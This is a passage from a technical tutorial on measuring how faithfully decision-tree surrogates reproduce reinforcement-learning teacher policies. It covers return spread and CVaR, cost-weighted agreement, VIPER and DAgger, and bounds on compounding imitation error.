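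An evaluator can extend the episode limit, start episodes from harder states or add disturbances. Each change creates a new task, so the evaluator has to run the teacher under the same conditions. The share of episodes that reach the limit is worth reporting whether or not the evaluator changes the task.

### Spread and the worst episodes

Policies with similar average returns can differ in reliability. In Ringer and Tokic's Cart Pole test, the teacher's return was 500 ± 0 and the tree's was 488 ± 59. They do not define the ± figures, but if these are standard deviations across episodes, the tree must have fallen far short of 500 in some episodes. For example, 96 per cent of episodes could have reached 500 steps while 4 per cent ended at about step 200.

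*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) proposes two measures for repeated episodes of a fixed policy. The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the returns. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst returns, such as the lowest 5 per cent. For the Cart Pole pattern just described, the interquartile range is zero because more than three quarters of the episodes reach 500. The average of the worst 5 per cent is about 260, compared with 500 for the teacher. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies CVaR to policies that defend computer networks.

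These measures describe how much the policy's returns vary, whereas a confidence interval describes uncertainty about their average. Running more episodes narrows the confidence interval but doesn't reduce the policy's variation. The worst 5 per cent of 100 episodes is only five episodes, so estimating CVaR requires a larger sample than estimating the average. Failures that occur in fewer than 5 per cent of episodes may not appear in the sample at all.

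### Two routes with the same return

Two policies may behave differently even when they earn the same return in every episode. In this maze, S is the start, G is the goal and the centre square is a wall. The agent loses one point per move.

```
┌───┬───┬───┐
│   │ G │   │
├───┼───┼───┤
│   │███│   │
├───┼───┼───┤
│   │ S │   │
└───┴───┴───┘
```

The teacher goes left, up twice and then right, while the surrogate goes right, up twice and then left. Both earn −4 in every episode, so the difference in return is always zero, and running more episodes would not show that the policies differ.

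If each policy also takes the shortest path from every other square, the two disagree only at S. Each acts in four squares per episode, so their action agreement is 75 per cent on the teacher's states and also on the surrogate's. The disagreement at S sends the surrogate down a corridor the teacher never enters. Anyone who used the surrogate to predict the teacher's route would be wrong in every episode, and an obstacle in the right-hand corridor would stop the surrogate but not the teacher.

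A difference in expected return proves that two policies differ, but different policies can also earn equal returns. Averages can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. In Sujit and colleagues' tests on a real robot arm, a model called π0.5 succeeded in 79.0 per cent of trials with several refinement steps and 78.5 per cent with one. But the one-step version was worse at closing an oven (74 per cent against 87) and better at opening it (73 per cent against 63).

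### Comparing returns from many starting states

Dahlin and colleagues propose a finer test that catches such cancellations. They start both policies from each of m states spread over the state space and record the return from each start. The list of returns is an *empirical value function*, written V̂_T for the teacher and V̂_S for the surrogate. The root mean square error between them is

RMSE = √[ (1/m) Σ_s (V̂_T(s) − V̂_S(s))² ]

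and the normalised version is

NRMSE = RMSE / max_s |V̂_S(s)|

Suppose the teacher earns 300 from one start and 500 from another, while the surrogate earns 500 and 300. Both average 400, but the RMSE is 200 and the NRMSE is 0.4.

When returns are negative, dividing by the surrogate's largest value shrinks the normalised error of a surrogate that fails badly from one start, because the failure makes the denominator larger. Dividing by the teacher's largest value instead would put all surrogates of the same teacher on one scale.

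For Cart Pole, Dahlin and colleagues used 625 starting states, with five values for each variable. The error generally fell as trees grew deeper, up to depth 8, although nearly all the ordinary trees had scored the maximum of 200 points in normal episodes. The test therefore showed differences between trees that those scores had hidden. Some of these differences may never matter in use, because this grid, like the one for action agreement, included states that good controllers seldom reach. In Mountain Car, with 400 starting states, the error varied little with depth, and action agreement on a grid predicted performance better.

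An evaluator could make the test more relevant by taking starting states from the teacher's recorded episodes, if the simulator can start from any chosen state. Random environments also require several episodes per start. If returns from a given start have a standard deviation of 50, one independent episode per policy would produce an RMSE of about 71 even for two identical policies. Averaging 25 episodes per policy from each start would reduce that to about 14.

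The test still compares only returns. In the two-route maze, both policies take the same number of moves from every square, so the error is zero even though they use different corridors.

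## Weighing a disagreement by what it costs

Action agreement counts every mismatch equally, whether it is harmless or ends the episode. Return reflects the damage but doesn't show which choices caused it. A formula from reinforcement learning theory connects the two measures by measuring the effect of each of the surrogate's choices in points of return.

### The price of one choice

Suppose the surrogate picks the action in state s and the teacher takes over for the rest of the episode. The expected return from s is then Q_T(s, π_S(s)). If the teacher acts throughout, it is V_T(s). The cost of the surrogate's choice is the difference:

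c(s) = V_T(s) − Q_T(s, π_S(s))

If the teacher would earn another 480 points from some Cart Pole state, but only 479.5 on average after the surrogate's push, that push loses 0.5 points. The loss is zero when both policies choose the same action, and negative when the surrogate's action is better.

The gap in return equals the horizon times the average cost over the states the surrogate visits:

J(π_T) − J(π_S) = H · E_{s∼d_S} [ V_T(s) − Q_T(s, π_S(s)) ]

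This follows from adding up the costs over one episode, in which the surrogate visits states s_0, s_1, … and receives rewards r_0, r_1, …. After the surrogate's choice at step t, the expected return is the average of r_t + V_T(s_{t+1}), so the cost at that step averages V_T(s_t) − r_t − V_T(s_{t+1}). In the sum, each V_T(s_{t+1}) cancels with the same term from the next step, leaving V_T(s_0), the teacher's expected return from the start, minus the surrogate's total reward. Averaging over episodes gives J(π_T) − J(π_S). If an episode ends early, the unused steps have zero cost.

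Kakade and Langford (2002) proved the discounted version in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. It replaces H with 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Bastani and colleagues use the fixed-horizon version in their work on VIPER. They define J as a cost, the negative of the return, so the left side of their formula is J(π_S) − J(π_T).

Since matching actions cost nothing, the gap also equals

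H · (1 − A_{d_S}) · c̄

where A_{d_S} is surrogate-state agreement and c̄ is the average cost of a disagreement. The table applies this to two surrogates with H = 500.

| Agreement | Disagreements per episode | Cost of each | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 99.8% | 1 | 100 | 100 |

The surrogate that disagrees a hundred times as often loses a hundredth as much.

A disagreement that improves on the teacher's action has a negative cost. Negative and positive costs can cancel in the average, so an evaluator should total them separately. Ringer and Tokic's Lunar Lander tree earned 84 points more than its teacher, so its costs must have added up to about −84 per episode, and at least some of its disagreements were improvements. If the teacher is optimal, no action can beat its choice, so no cost is negative.

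Running both policies and comparing their returns is a simpler way to find the total loss. Estimating the loss from each disagreement is useful when the evaluator wants to know which states the loss comes from.

### A near-perfect copy that earns nothing

Bastani and colleagues constructed a task in which agreement ranks two surrogates in the wrong order. The agent starts in the middle of a row of positions numbered from −k to k. With k = 9, the horizon is 3(k + 1) = 30 steps.

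```
 −9  ←  −8  ⇄  −7  ⇄  …  ⇄  0  ⇄  …  ⇄  7  ⇄  8  →  9
  0      ↓                start                     29.5
        30
```

Moving down from −8 earns 30 points, and reaching 9 earns 30 − α, which is 29.5 for α = 0.5. Reaching −9 earns nothing. Each of these ends the episode. The teacher moves left to −8, then down, and earns 30.

One surrogate always goes left. It matches the teacher until position −8, where it continues to −9 and earns no reward. Another always goes right and earns 29.5, although it matches the teacher only at position 9, where right is the only move available.

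| Surrogate | Agreement in the proof | Agreement before the episode ends | Total cost | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 96.7% | 90% | 30 | 0 |
| Always right | 3.3% | 10% | 0.5 | 29.5 |

The proof gives disagreement rates of 1/H for the left-going policy and 1 − 1/H for the right-going one. Both policies finish in ten steps, so these rates include 20 steps after the end, when there are no actions left to choose. Over the first ten steps, the left-going policy disagrees with the teacher once and the right-going policy disagrees nine times.

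The points lost at each disagreement explain the returns. At −8, going left loses all 30 points. Going right from positions 0 to 7 loses nothing, because a teacher that took over one step later could still turn round in time to collect the 30. Only the step from 8 to 9 is irreversible, and it loses 0.5 points.

### The costs have to match the states

The formula is exact when it combines the teacher's values with the surrogate's states. It can be badly wrong when it uses the teacher's states instead, which are often the only data available. Suppose position 9 gave no reward. The right-going surrogate would then lose all 30 points. The teacher visits only positions 0 to −8, where a single step to the right loses nothing because the teacher could still turn back, so the estimated loss would be zero. The estimate misses the mistake that loses the points because it happens at position 8, which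 is not in the teacher's data.

Exchanging the roles of the two policies gives another exact version:

J(π_T) − J(π_S) = H · E_{s∼d_T} [ Q_S(s, π_T(s)) − V_S(s) ]

This uses the teacher's states but the surrogate's values, which an evaluator can estimate by running the surrogate from states the teacher visited. It correctly gives a loss of 30 in the altered task, because moving down at −8 earns 30, while following the surrogate from there earns nothing.

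Garrido-Merchán uses the discounted form of this version to certify how much return a set of rules can lose. A bound based only on the disagreement rate ε must allow for the worst possible loss at every mismatch, so it equals 2R_max · ε/(1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest possible reward in one step. At γ = 0.99 that is 20,000 · R_max · ε, while the returns of any two policies can differ by at most 200 · R_max. The bound is therefore useless unless ε is below 1 per cent. On the small key-and-door task, using the actual advantages at the states where the policies disagree tightened the guarantee by a median factor of about 13,700, and the resulting guarantee was informative for all 15 teachers.

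For larger tasks, it is safer to use costs on the teacher's states to guide fitting, and then run the surrogate to see how well it performs. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) does this with a tree that decides when an overloaded language-model service should lower the quality of its answers. The fitting objective multiplies the cost of the tree's choice in each state by how often the optimal policy visits that state. A simulation of the finished tree then measures its performance.

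### How VIPER uses costs to fit a tree

Ordinary distillation treats every recorded state as equally important. VIPER gives each state the weight

w(s) = V_T(s) − min_a Q_T(s, a)

which is the cost of the worst available action. The weight is large in *critical states*, where the choice of action changes the expected return greatly. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Run the teacher for M episodes and record each state with the teacher's action.
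2. Calculate w(s) for every recorded state.
3. Draw a new data set from the records, choosing each one with probability proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a decision tree to the new data set with CART.
5. Run this tree for M episodes, label the states it reaches with the teacher's actions, add them to the records and return to step 2.
6. After N rounds, keep the tree that performs best in validation.

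Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of ten episodes for Pong. VIPER takes the repeated rounds from an older method, DAgger, and adds the weights. It applies them by drawing a new data set in which a state with twice the weight appears about twice as often, so CART needs no changes.

Suppose the records contain 1,000 upright Cart Pole states, where the two pushes are worth 480 and 479.5, and one state with a falling pole, where they are worth 480 and 10. Each upright state has weight 0.5 and the falling state has weight 470. Resampling by weight raises the falling state's share of the examples from 0.1 per cent to about 48 per cent, so misclassifying it adds much more to CART's training error.

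The same weights turn action agreement into *cost-weighted agreement*:

A_w = Σ w(s) · 1{π_S(s) = π_T(s)} / Σ w(s)

where both sums run over the test states. On the 1,001 states just described, two surrogates would score as follows.

| Surrogate's mistakes | Plain agreement | Cost-weighted agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The falling state only | 99.9% | 51.5% |
| 300 upright states | 70.0% | 84.5% |

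### Whether the weights help in practice

In Bastani and colleagues' Pong experiments, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes for a perfect score, compared with 7,967 for DAgger without weights. For a score of 20 out of 21, VIPER's tree had 127 nodes and DAgger's had 3,459.

Later comparisons found much less benefit. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, tested both methods on the standard Atari version of Pong and found that trees of equal size scored about the same on average. They suggest that the teacher's Q-values may have been inaccurate. Their trees also differed from VIPER's in that they could test the difference between two variables and were limited by number of leaves instead of depth.

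*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) compares VIPER with a similar method without weights. The table gives average returns over 25 trials.

| Task | Tree depth | Without weights | VIPER | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 5 | 446 | 457 | 500 |
| Cart Pole | 8 | 476 | 480 | 500 |
| Acrobot | 5 | −97 | −77 | −72 |
| Acrobot | 8 | −75 | −75 | −72 |
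| Lunar Lander | 5 | −197 | −200 | 241 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | −150 | −169 | 241 |

Only the small Acrobot tree gained much from the weights, and on Lunar Lander both methods failed. In their larger 2025 study, however, Kohler and colleagues found that the weighted method did best on Atari games described by object positions. The argument for weighting is sound, but the measured benefit varies by task.

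### Pricing every action

VIPER weights every mistake as if the surrogate had picked the worst action. If three actions are worth 100, 99.9 and 0, the state has weight 100 even if the surrogate picks the action worth 99.9.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, use the cost of the action the tree actually chooses. Their objective is to minimise

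Σ_s −A_T(s, π_S(s)), where A_T(s, a) = Q_T(s, a) − V_T(s)

The negative advantage −A_T equals c(s). Each leaf outputs the action with the lowest total −A_T over its states, instead of the most common label.

The two approaches can produce different behaviour. Suppose one leaf covers two equally common road situations. The teacher steers left round an obstacle in one and right in the other. Steering the correct way is worth 10 points, braking 9.9 and steering the wrong way 0. VIPER gives both situations a weight of 10, so the leaf outputs one of the two steering actions and loses 10 points in the other situation. Under Li and colleagues' objective, the leaf outputs "brake" and loses 0.1 points in each. The car is much safer, but the tree disagrees with the teacher in both situations instead of one.

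Li and colleagues choose splits by the entropy of the costs, which measures how evenly the costs are spread across the actions. Lowest cost alone is a poor guide because the total cost does not change when both halves of a split would output the same action as the undivided group, so all such splits look equally useless.

Their data came from the teacher's episodes, so the objective combines the teacher's values with the teacher's states. They justify this for large trees, which can stay close to the teacher's path. For small trees, they add a fixed penalty λ for every disagreement:

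Σ_s [ −A_T(s, π_S(s)) + λ · 1{π_S(s) ≠ π_T(s)} ]

On the 200-step Cart Pole, trees of at most seven nodes averaged 112.5 points with costs alone, 167.8 with ordinary distillation and 194.0 with both terms. At 31 nodes, the averages were 199.2 with costs alone, 190.0 with ordinary distillation and 194.7 with both. Adding plain agreement to the costs thus helped most when the tree was too small to follow the teacher closely. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for using both. Its bound on the performance difference has one term for the surrogate's advantage over the teacher and another for their similarity.

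Some version of Li and colleagues' method had the best return in 15 of 18 combinations of task and tree size. That count somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because four versions of it competed against three other methods and the penalty λ was chosen from five values to give the highest return. In Pong, their method scored about as well as VIPER with trees of the same maximum size, but the states it visited were closer to the teacher's, with a maximum mean discrepancy of 0.09 compared with 0.34 for VIPER.

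### A better tree of the same size

Even with exact Q-values, imitating the teacher may not produce the best small tree. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) compared VIPER with a solver that searches directly for the tree with the highest return. The comparison used 13 small tasks and trees of depth 3 (at most eight leaves). VIPER learned from an optimal teacher with Q-values computed from a full model of the task, so poor estimates of Q cannot explain its results.

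After two hours, the solver's trees matched or beat VIPER's on 11 tasks. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1, the averages for three of the tasks were:

| Task | VIPER | Direct search |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 12 × 12 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| XOR | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random player | 0.80 | 0.43 |

In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses slippery ice without falling into holes. The optimal teacher often travelled through the right side of the map, and VIPER used some of its few leaves to copy the teacher's actions there. The resulting tree never reached that side, and it had too few other leaves to avoid the holes on the left. A small tree would have done better with a simpler route, even though that meant disagreeing with the teacher.

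XOR is hard for a different reason. CART chooses one split at a time, but the correct action depends on two variables together, so no single split helps much. Reweighting the data does not fix this.

The direct search requires the probability of every transition, whereas VIPER needs only a simulator and a teacher. The solver proved its tree optimal on seven of the 13 tasks and did worse than VIPER on tic-tac-toe, which has 2,424 states. So even if a VIPER tree scores low, another tree of the same size might be able to do the task.

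### Where the costs come from

Outside small tasks, Q-values are estimates. VIPER's weight depends on the value of the worst action, which a well-trained teacher seldom takes, so the estimate of that value may be based on little experience. If the true gap between two actions is 0.5 and the estimates are off by 5, the weight mostly reflects error.

For teachers without a Q-function, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the teacher's action probability:

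Q(s, a) = log π_T(a|s)

This comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, where the agent also earns reward for keeping its choices varied. In that setting, an action's probability is proportional to exp(Q), so the difference between two actions' log-probabilities equals the difference between their Q-values. Li and colleagues make the same assumption to obtain advantages from a policy.

Ordinary PPO training does not guarantee that gaps in log-probability reflect differences in return. A 51–49 split between two actions gives a gap of 0.04 and a 99–1 split gives a gap of 4.6, so weighting disagreements by the gap makes the second state count about 115 times as much. But the teacher may choose an action with 99 per cent probability whether the alternative would lose one point or a hundred. The log-probabilities show how strongly the teacher prefers an action, which is only a rough indication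 of how much return is at stake.

If a simulator can start from any state, an evaluator doesn't need a Q-function to measure the return lost to a disagreement. The evaluator starts from state s, applies the surrogate's action once, lets the teacher choose every later action, and compares the return with the teacher's own return from s. Small losses take many runs to measure. If returns have a standard deviation of 50, measuring the loss at one state to a standard error of 0.5 takes 20,000 independent pairs of runs. Using the same random numbers in both runs of a pair can reduce the number of pairs needed.

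An evaluator can also train a separate model to estimate how much return a disagreement loses. *Learning Advantage Function Surrogates via Convex Conjugate Matching* (2026) does this for a policy that decides how much stock to order. The policy gives the best quantity but not the cost of ordering a different amount, so a second training stage learns that cost by varying prices. The learned model has its own errors, so an evaluator should check it against simulated returns before using it to grade a surrogate.

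### What a low cost leaves out

A cost-weighted score is a poor measure of how well the surrogate explains the teacher. The surrogate that was wrong in 300 upright Cart Pole states scored 84.5 per cent, but it mispredicts the teacher's push in 30 per cent of the 1,001 states. In the two-route maze, the average cost is zero although the surrogate never takes the teacher's route.

Weighting disagreements by lost reward also leaves out anything the reward doesn't measure. For example, if the reward counts only the steps survived, this weighting doesn't capture the abrupt switching between force levels described earlier.

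Evaluations should therefore report plain agreement beside any cost-weighted score, measured on the same states. High plain agreement with low weighted agreement points to a few serious errors. The reverse pattern suggests a surrogate that may control the system well but often chooses different actions from the teacher.

### Disagreements that change the next state

Some disagreements make no difference to what happens next. For example, an agent in a narrow corridor stays where it is whether it pushes against the left wall or the right. In *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations*, Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues (2022) exclude such cases by counting only *diverging states*, where the two policies take different actions that lead to different next states. They wanted to explain to users how a new policy differs from a familiar one.

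For policies or environments with randomness, the paper compares the most probable actions and the most probable next states. A state also counts as diverging if these match but their probabilities differ by more than chosen thresholds. In the paper's 11-state example, the policies choose different actions in three states, but only two of these diverge because both actions lead to the same next state in the third.

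Yao and colleagues find diverging states in a large task by running one policy until the two policies diverge, then following each separately. The number of branches grows exponentially, so they limit how many times a run can split.

Counting diverging states requires a simulator or a model of the task, but no Q-function. It also detects differences in behavior that don't change the return. Both routes in the two-route maze earn the same return, but the start is still a diverging state, so the count would show that the surrogate takes a different route.

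The count still treats all divergences equally. In the obstacle-free grid described earlier, the starting state counts as diverging even though it makes no difference whether the agent goes up or right first. The count may also miss a rare accident. If two actions usually lead to the same next state but one has a 5 per cent chance of a crash, the state counts as diverging only if the threshold for next-state probabilities is below 0.05. In continuous tasks such as Cart Pole, almost any change of action alters the next state slightly, so the evaluator also has to decide how large a difference matters.

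## How small errors compound over an episode

A surrogate fitted to the teacher's episodes has examples only from states the teacher visits. When the surrogate acts on its own, a mistake can take it to other states, where further mistakes are more likely. This change in states is called covariate shift, and the growing loss is called compounding error. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the lost return can grow with the square of the episode's length. Later work has found conditions under which it grows more slowly and others under which it grows much faster.

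### One wrong push

Suppose a Cart Pole teacher keeps the pole within 2 degrees of upright, so all the tree's training states lie in that range. The tree then pushes the wrong way once. Each push changes the pole's angular velocity by about 0.3 radians per second, so the velocity differs by about 0.6 from what the right push would have produced. Even if all later pushes are the same in both cases, the pole leans roughly 3 degrees further after five steps. The tree now has to act at a lean of 4 or 5 degrees, where it has no training examples.

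A tree still outputs an action in states missing from the teacher's data. Its outermost leaves have no outer limit, so a pole leaning 5 degrees to the right falls into the same leaf as some pole leaning 2 degrees. This works if the leaf's action is to push right, but fails if the action is to push left because the poles leaning 2 degrees in the teacher's data were always swinging back already.

Errors compound more when the surrogate takes longer to return to familiar states. Suppose it disagrees with the teacher in 1 per cent of familiar states and 30 per cent of unfamiliar ones, and every disagreement in a familiar state leads to an unfamiliar one. If the surrogate has a 20 per cent chance of returning at each step, it agrees with the teacher in about 97.6 per cent of states in the long run. If the chance is only 1 per cent, agreement falls to 84.5 per cent, even though agreement measured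 on the teacher's states is 99 per cent in both cases.

### Five hundred steps at 99 per cent agreement

If disagreements occur independently with a 1 per cent chance at each step, the probability of getting through 500 steps without one is

0.99^500 ≈ 0.0066

or about 0.7 per cent. An average episode contains five disagreements. For an even chance of an episode with none, agreement would have to be 99.86 per cent.

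These figures measure how much error to expect in an episode, not whether the surrogate will fail. A wrong push when the pole is upright may lower the score by half a point, and the next few pushes can correct it. A surrogate could disagree with its teacher five times in every episode and still balance the pole for all 500 steps.

Real disagreements tend to cluster because consecutive states are similar. Suppose each episode lasts 500 steps, and one teacher episode in 20 contains 100 disagreements while the other 19 contain none. Agreement is still 99 per cent, but 95 per cent of episodes have no disagreement. Let φ be the share of the teacher's episodes in which the surrogate would disagree at least once. At 99 per cent agreement, φ can be anywhere from 1 to 100 per cent, so it is worth reporting separately.

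### Why the loss can grow with the square of the horizon

The classical bound assumes that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. Let ε = 1 − A_{d_T} be the disagreement rate on the teacher's states. For two deterministic policies, the derivation has two parts.

1. Start both policies from the same state and give the environment the same random numbers. The two episodes are identical until the surrogate first chooses a different action. With probability 1 − φ this never happens and the returns are equal. Otherwise the surrogate can lose at most H points. The expected loss is therefore at most Hφ.
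2. A teacher episode contains Hε disagreements on average. The probability of at least one cannot exceed the average number, so φ ≤ Hε.

Together these give

J(π_T) − J(π_S) ≤ Hφ ≤ H²ε

One factor of H comes from the number of steps at which a mistake can happen, and the other from the number of steps a mistake can affect.

For H = 500 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2,500 points, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than 500. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) includes this limit by writing the bound as min{H, εH²}. The εH² term is informative only when ε is below 1/H, which here means agreement above 99.8 per cent. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 5 points would require agreement of at least 99.998 per cent. Even with no disagreements in the sample, an evaluator would need about 150,000 independent states to establish that rate with 95 per cent confidence.

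The quantity φ can give a much better guarantee from the same recordings. In the clustered example, φ is 5 per cent, so the loss is at most 25 points. When disagreements are independent, φ is 99.3 per cent and the upper limit on the loss is 497 points, which is almost useless.

The H²ε bound cannot be tightened using ε alone, because some tasks reach it. One example is a 500-step task that begins at a junction, where the right turn earns one point per step and the wrong turn earns nothing for the whole episode. A surrogate that takes the wrong turn in 5 per cent of episodes and otherwise copies the teacher perfectly errs at one step in 10,000, so its teacher-state agreement is 99.99 per cent. It loses an average of 0.05 × 500 = 25 points per episode, which is exactly H²ε (500² × 0.0001).

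Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite another case, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. It errs 1 per cent of the time when given the correct previous item. When it uses its own previous output instead, one error can make its later predictions wrong until another error happens to cancel the first. Their formula gives about 225 expected errors in 500 steps, compared with five when the program is always given the correct previous item.

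### Training on the surrogate's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed *DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation, to train the surrogate on states it reaches itself. Its steps are the same as VIPER's, without the cost weights. The first surrogate learns from the teacher's episodes. In each later round, the latest surrogate acts, the teacher labels the states that surrogate reaches, and a new surrogate learns from all the state-action pairs collected so far.

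In the pole example, the surrogate's wrong push leaves the pole leaning 5 degrees, the teacher supplies the correct push for that lean, and the next tree has an example of how to recover. The teacher can also control some steps in early rounds, because a poor surrogate may otherwise collect many states that a better one would never reach. Ross and colleagues found that leaving the surrogate in full control after the first round often worked best. Labelling these states would take a person a lot of work, but a network can do it with very little computation.

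Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, applied DAgger to a small network that had learned a shooting game from a scripted teacher. Retraining cut its disagreement with the teacher in states the network itself reached from 22.7 to 14.9 per cent. Adding the same number of states from the teacher's games did not improve its shooting accuracy as much, so the benefit depended on which states were added, not only on how many.

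The exact cost formula for the gap in return leads to a bound based on the surrogate's own states. Let ε_S be the disagreement rate on those states, and let u be the most that one wrong action can cost in any state the surrogate reaches, if the teacher takes over afterwards. Matching actions cost nothing and each disagreement costs at most u, so

J(π_T) − J(π_S) = H · E_{s∼d_S}[c(s)] ≤ uHε_S

The table evaluates both bounds for H = 500 and a disagreement rate of 1 per cent.

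| Bound | States used for the disagreement rate | Largest cost of one mistake, u | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| H²ε | Teacher's | not used | 2,500 |
| uHε_S | Surrogate's | 1 | 5 |
| uHε_S | Surrogate's | 10 | 50 |
| uHε_S | Surrogate's | 100 | 500 |
| uHε_S | Surrogate's | 500 | 2,500 |

At this disagreement rate, the uHε_S bound is informative only if u is below 100. Ross and colleagues explain that u stays small when the teacher can recover from any mistake within a few steps. Bastani and colleagues point out that u can be on the order of H in Cart Pole, because no more reward is earned after the pole falls. If the worst wrong push reduces the total reward by 470 points, the bound is 2,350, even if the surrogate always pushes correctly when the pole is about to fall.

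Ross and colleagues also proved that, with unlimited data in each round and a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH, at least one surrogate produced by DAgger loses no more than uHε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is the lowest error rate that any single policy of the allowed type could achieve on the states from all the rounds together. If every tree of the permitted size fits those states badly, ε_N stays high however many rounds DAgger runs.

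DAgger does not help on every task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can achieve slower growth than H² in the worst case, even if it can query the teacher during training. These tasks include some where a mistake cannot be undone, because correct labels for the states that follow cannot help the student recover.

### When longer episodes need not make copying harder

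For more than a decade, the H² bound was a standard argument for methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that ordinary copying from the teacher's episodes can avoid the extra factor of H if the surrogate outputs probabilities and training minimises the *log loss*:

Σ log [ 1 / π_S(a|s) ]

The sum runs over every recorded state s and the teacher's action a. For a deterministic teacher, with probability at least 1 − δ,

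J(π_T) − J(π_S) ≤ 8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest possible total reward in an episode, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of recorded episodes. The horizon does not appear separately. If a task pays a single reward at the end, R stays the same however long the episode lasts. If it pays up to one point per step, R equals H and the bound grows in proportion to H instead of H².

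With a million candidate policies, R = H = 500, δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the bound on the loss is about 70 points. The older analysis, which counts mismatched actions step by step, gives a bound of about 4,200 points for the same data, ignoring constant factors.

The improvement comes from treating each episode as a unit. The log losses summed over an episode give the log loss for the teacher's whole sequence of actions, so minimising this sum directly limits φ, the chance that the surrogate departs from the teacher at any point in the episode. Foster and colleagues also show that φ is the same whether the teacher or the surrogate runs the episode, because the two follow the same path until they first disagree. Limiting φ on the teacher's episodes therefore limits it on the surrogate's, with no penalty for covariate shift.

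The result has several conditions:

- The candidate policies must include the teacher itself, which theorists call *realizability*.
- The total reward must have a known limit.
- The surrogate must use the same rule, or at least shared parameters, at every step. With a separate rule for each step, ln|Π| grows with H and the extra factor returns.
- The teacher must be deterministic. If it samples its actions, the guaranteed loss shrinks only with √n in general, and tasks with a reward at every step can again require a number of episodes proportional to H².

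Foster and colleagues prove that, under the first three conditions and with a deterministic teacher, DAgger and similar methods cannot do better in general, although they can on some kinds of task.

Foster and colleagues used surrogates with the same network design as the teacher, to make sure an exact copy was possible. Longer episodes did not noticeably increase the loss on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, or on the Atari game BeamRider. The loss grew with length in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, which they attribute to the teacher's policy becoming more complex as the sequences got longer.

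### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Continuous actions almost never match exactly, so ε is close to 1 and bounds based on matching are useless. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied what happens when the surrogate's actions are only close to the teacher's in the states the teacher visits.

Errors can compound exponentially even in systems where disturbances die away exponentially fast, both with no control and under the teacher's control. Tasks exist in such systems where the teacher is deterministic and smooth (its output changes gradually with the state), yet any smooth, deterministic surrogate trained only on the teacher's episodes can make errors about 1.05^H times as large as those achievable on the teacher's states, where H is the number of steps in the episode. This factor is about 130 for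 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The proven growth stops at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the surrogate is.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the teacher's data but need different corrections away from the teacher's path. A simplified version shows the problem:

next state = ±1.05 × state + action

The surrogate's designer does not know whether the sign is plus or minus. Near zero, a smooth policy that keeps a state of zero at zero behaves approximately like action = k × state, so each step multiplies the state by k + 1.05 or k − 1.05, depending on the sign. For any k, at least one of these factors is 1.05 or larger in size. With the corresponding sign, an initial error of 0.001 grows to at least 0.13 after 100 steps and 17 after 200.

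This simplified system is unstable by itself, but in the systems used for the theorem, errors would fade if the controller did nothing. They grow because the controller tries to copy the teacher. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations, random actions eventually did better than every learned policy. During ordinary training, the error on held-out teacher data fell while the error in the surrogate's own episodes rose.

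The surrogate can avoid this failure by allowing abrupt jumps in its output, using past states as well as the present one, or adding randomness that depends on the state. Knowing how the system responds to actions also helps, because the designer can then rule out policies that destabilise it. Error growth is also limited if the teacher's episodes are spread widely enough around its usual path. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system may be unstable without control and the state has enough dimensions, errors can grow like 2^H for any kind of surrogate that learns only from the teacher's episodes.

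Random noise can make the teacher's recordings more varied without repeated rounds of DAgger. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) adds noise to the teacher's actions during recording, so that the data show how the teacher recovers. For a pole-balancing teacher, this would mean adding small random forces and recording its corrections. The paper proves that such data can be enough for near-optimal copying in continuous control.

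A tree with a few fixed force levels also has a rounding error at every step. Whether these errors accumulate depends on the system. Suppose that under the teacher's control the effect of any disturbance shrinks by a factor η at each step, and that the surrogate's action is within e of the teacher's in every state the surrogate visits. By Simchowitz and colleagues' definition of stability, the surrogate's path then stays within

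C · e / (1 − η)

of the teacher's, where C is a constant of the system. With C = 1, η = 0.9 and e = 0.1, the gap never exceeds 1, however long the episode lasts. The condition on e has to hold in the surrogate's states, so measuring the rounding error only on the teacher's states does not establish it.

Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, prove that the loss from rounding actions grows only polynomially with H if the system is stable and the rounded policy gives similar action probabilities in similar states. A deterministic tree fails the strict form of the second condition, because two almost identical states on either side of a threshold can get different actions. A relaxed form ignores jumps below a chosen size, so a tree with many closely spaced force levels is more likely to meet it than one that switches between full left and full right.

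### When a small tree cannot represent the network

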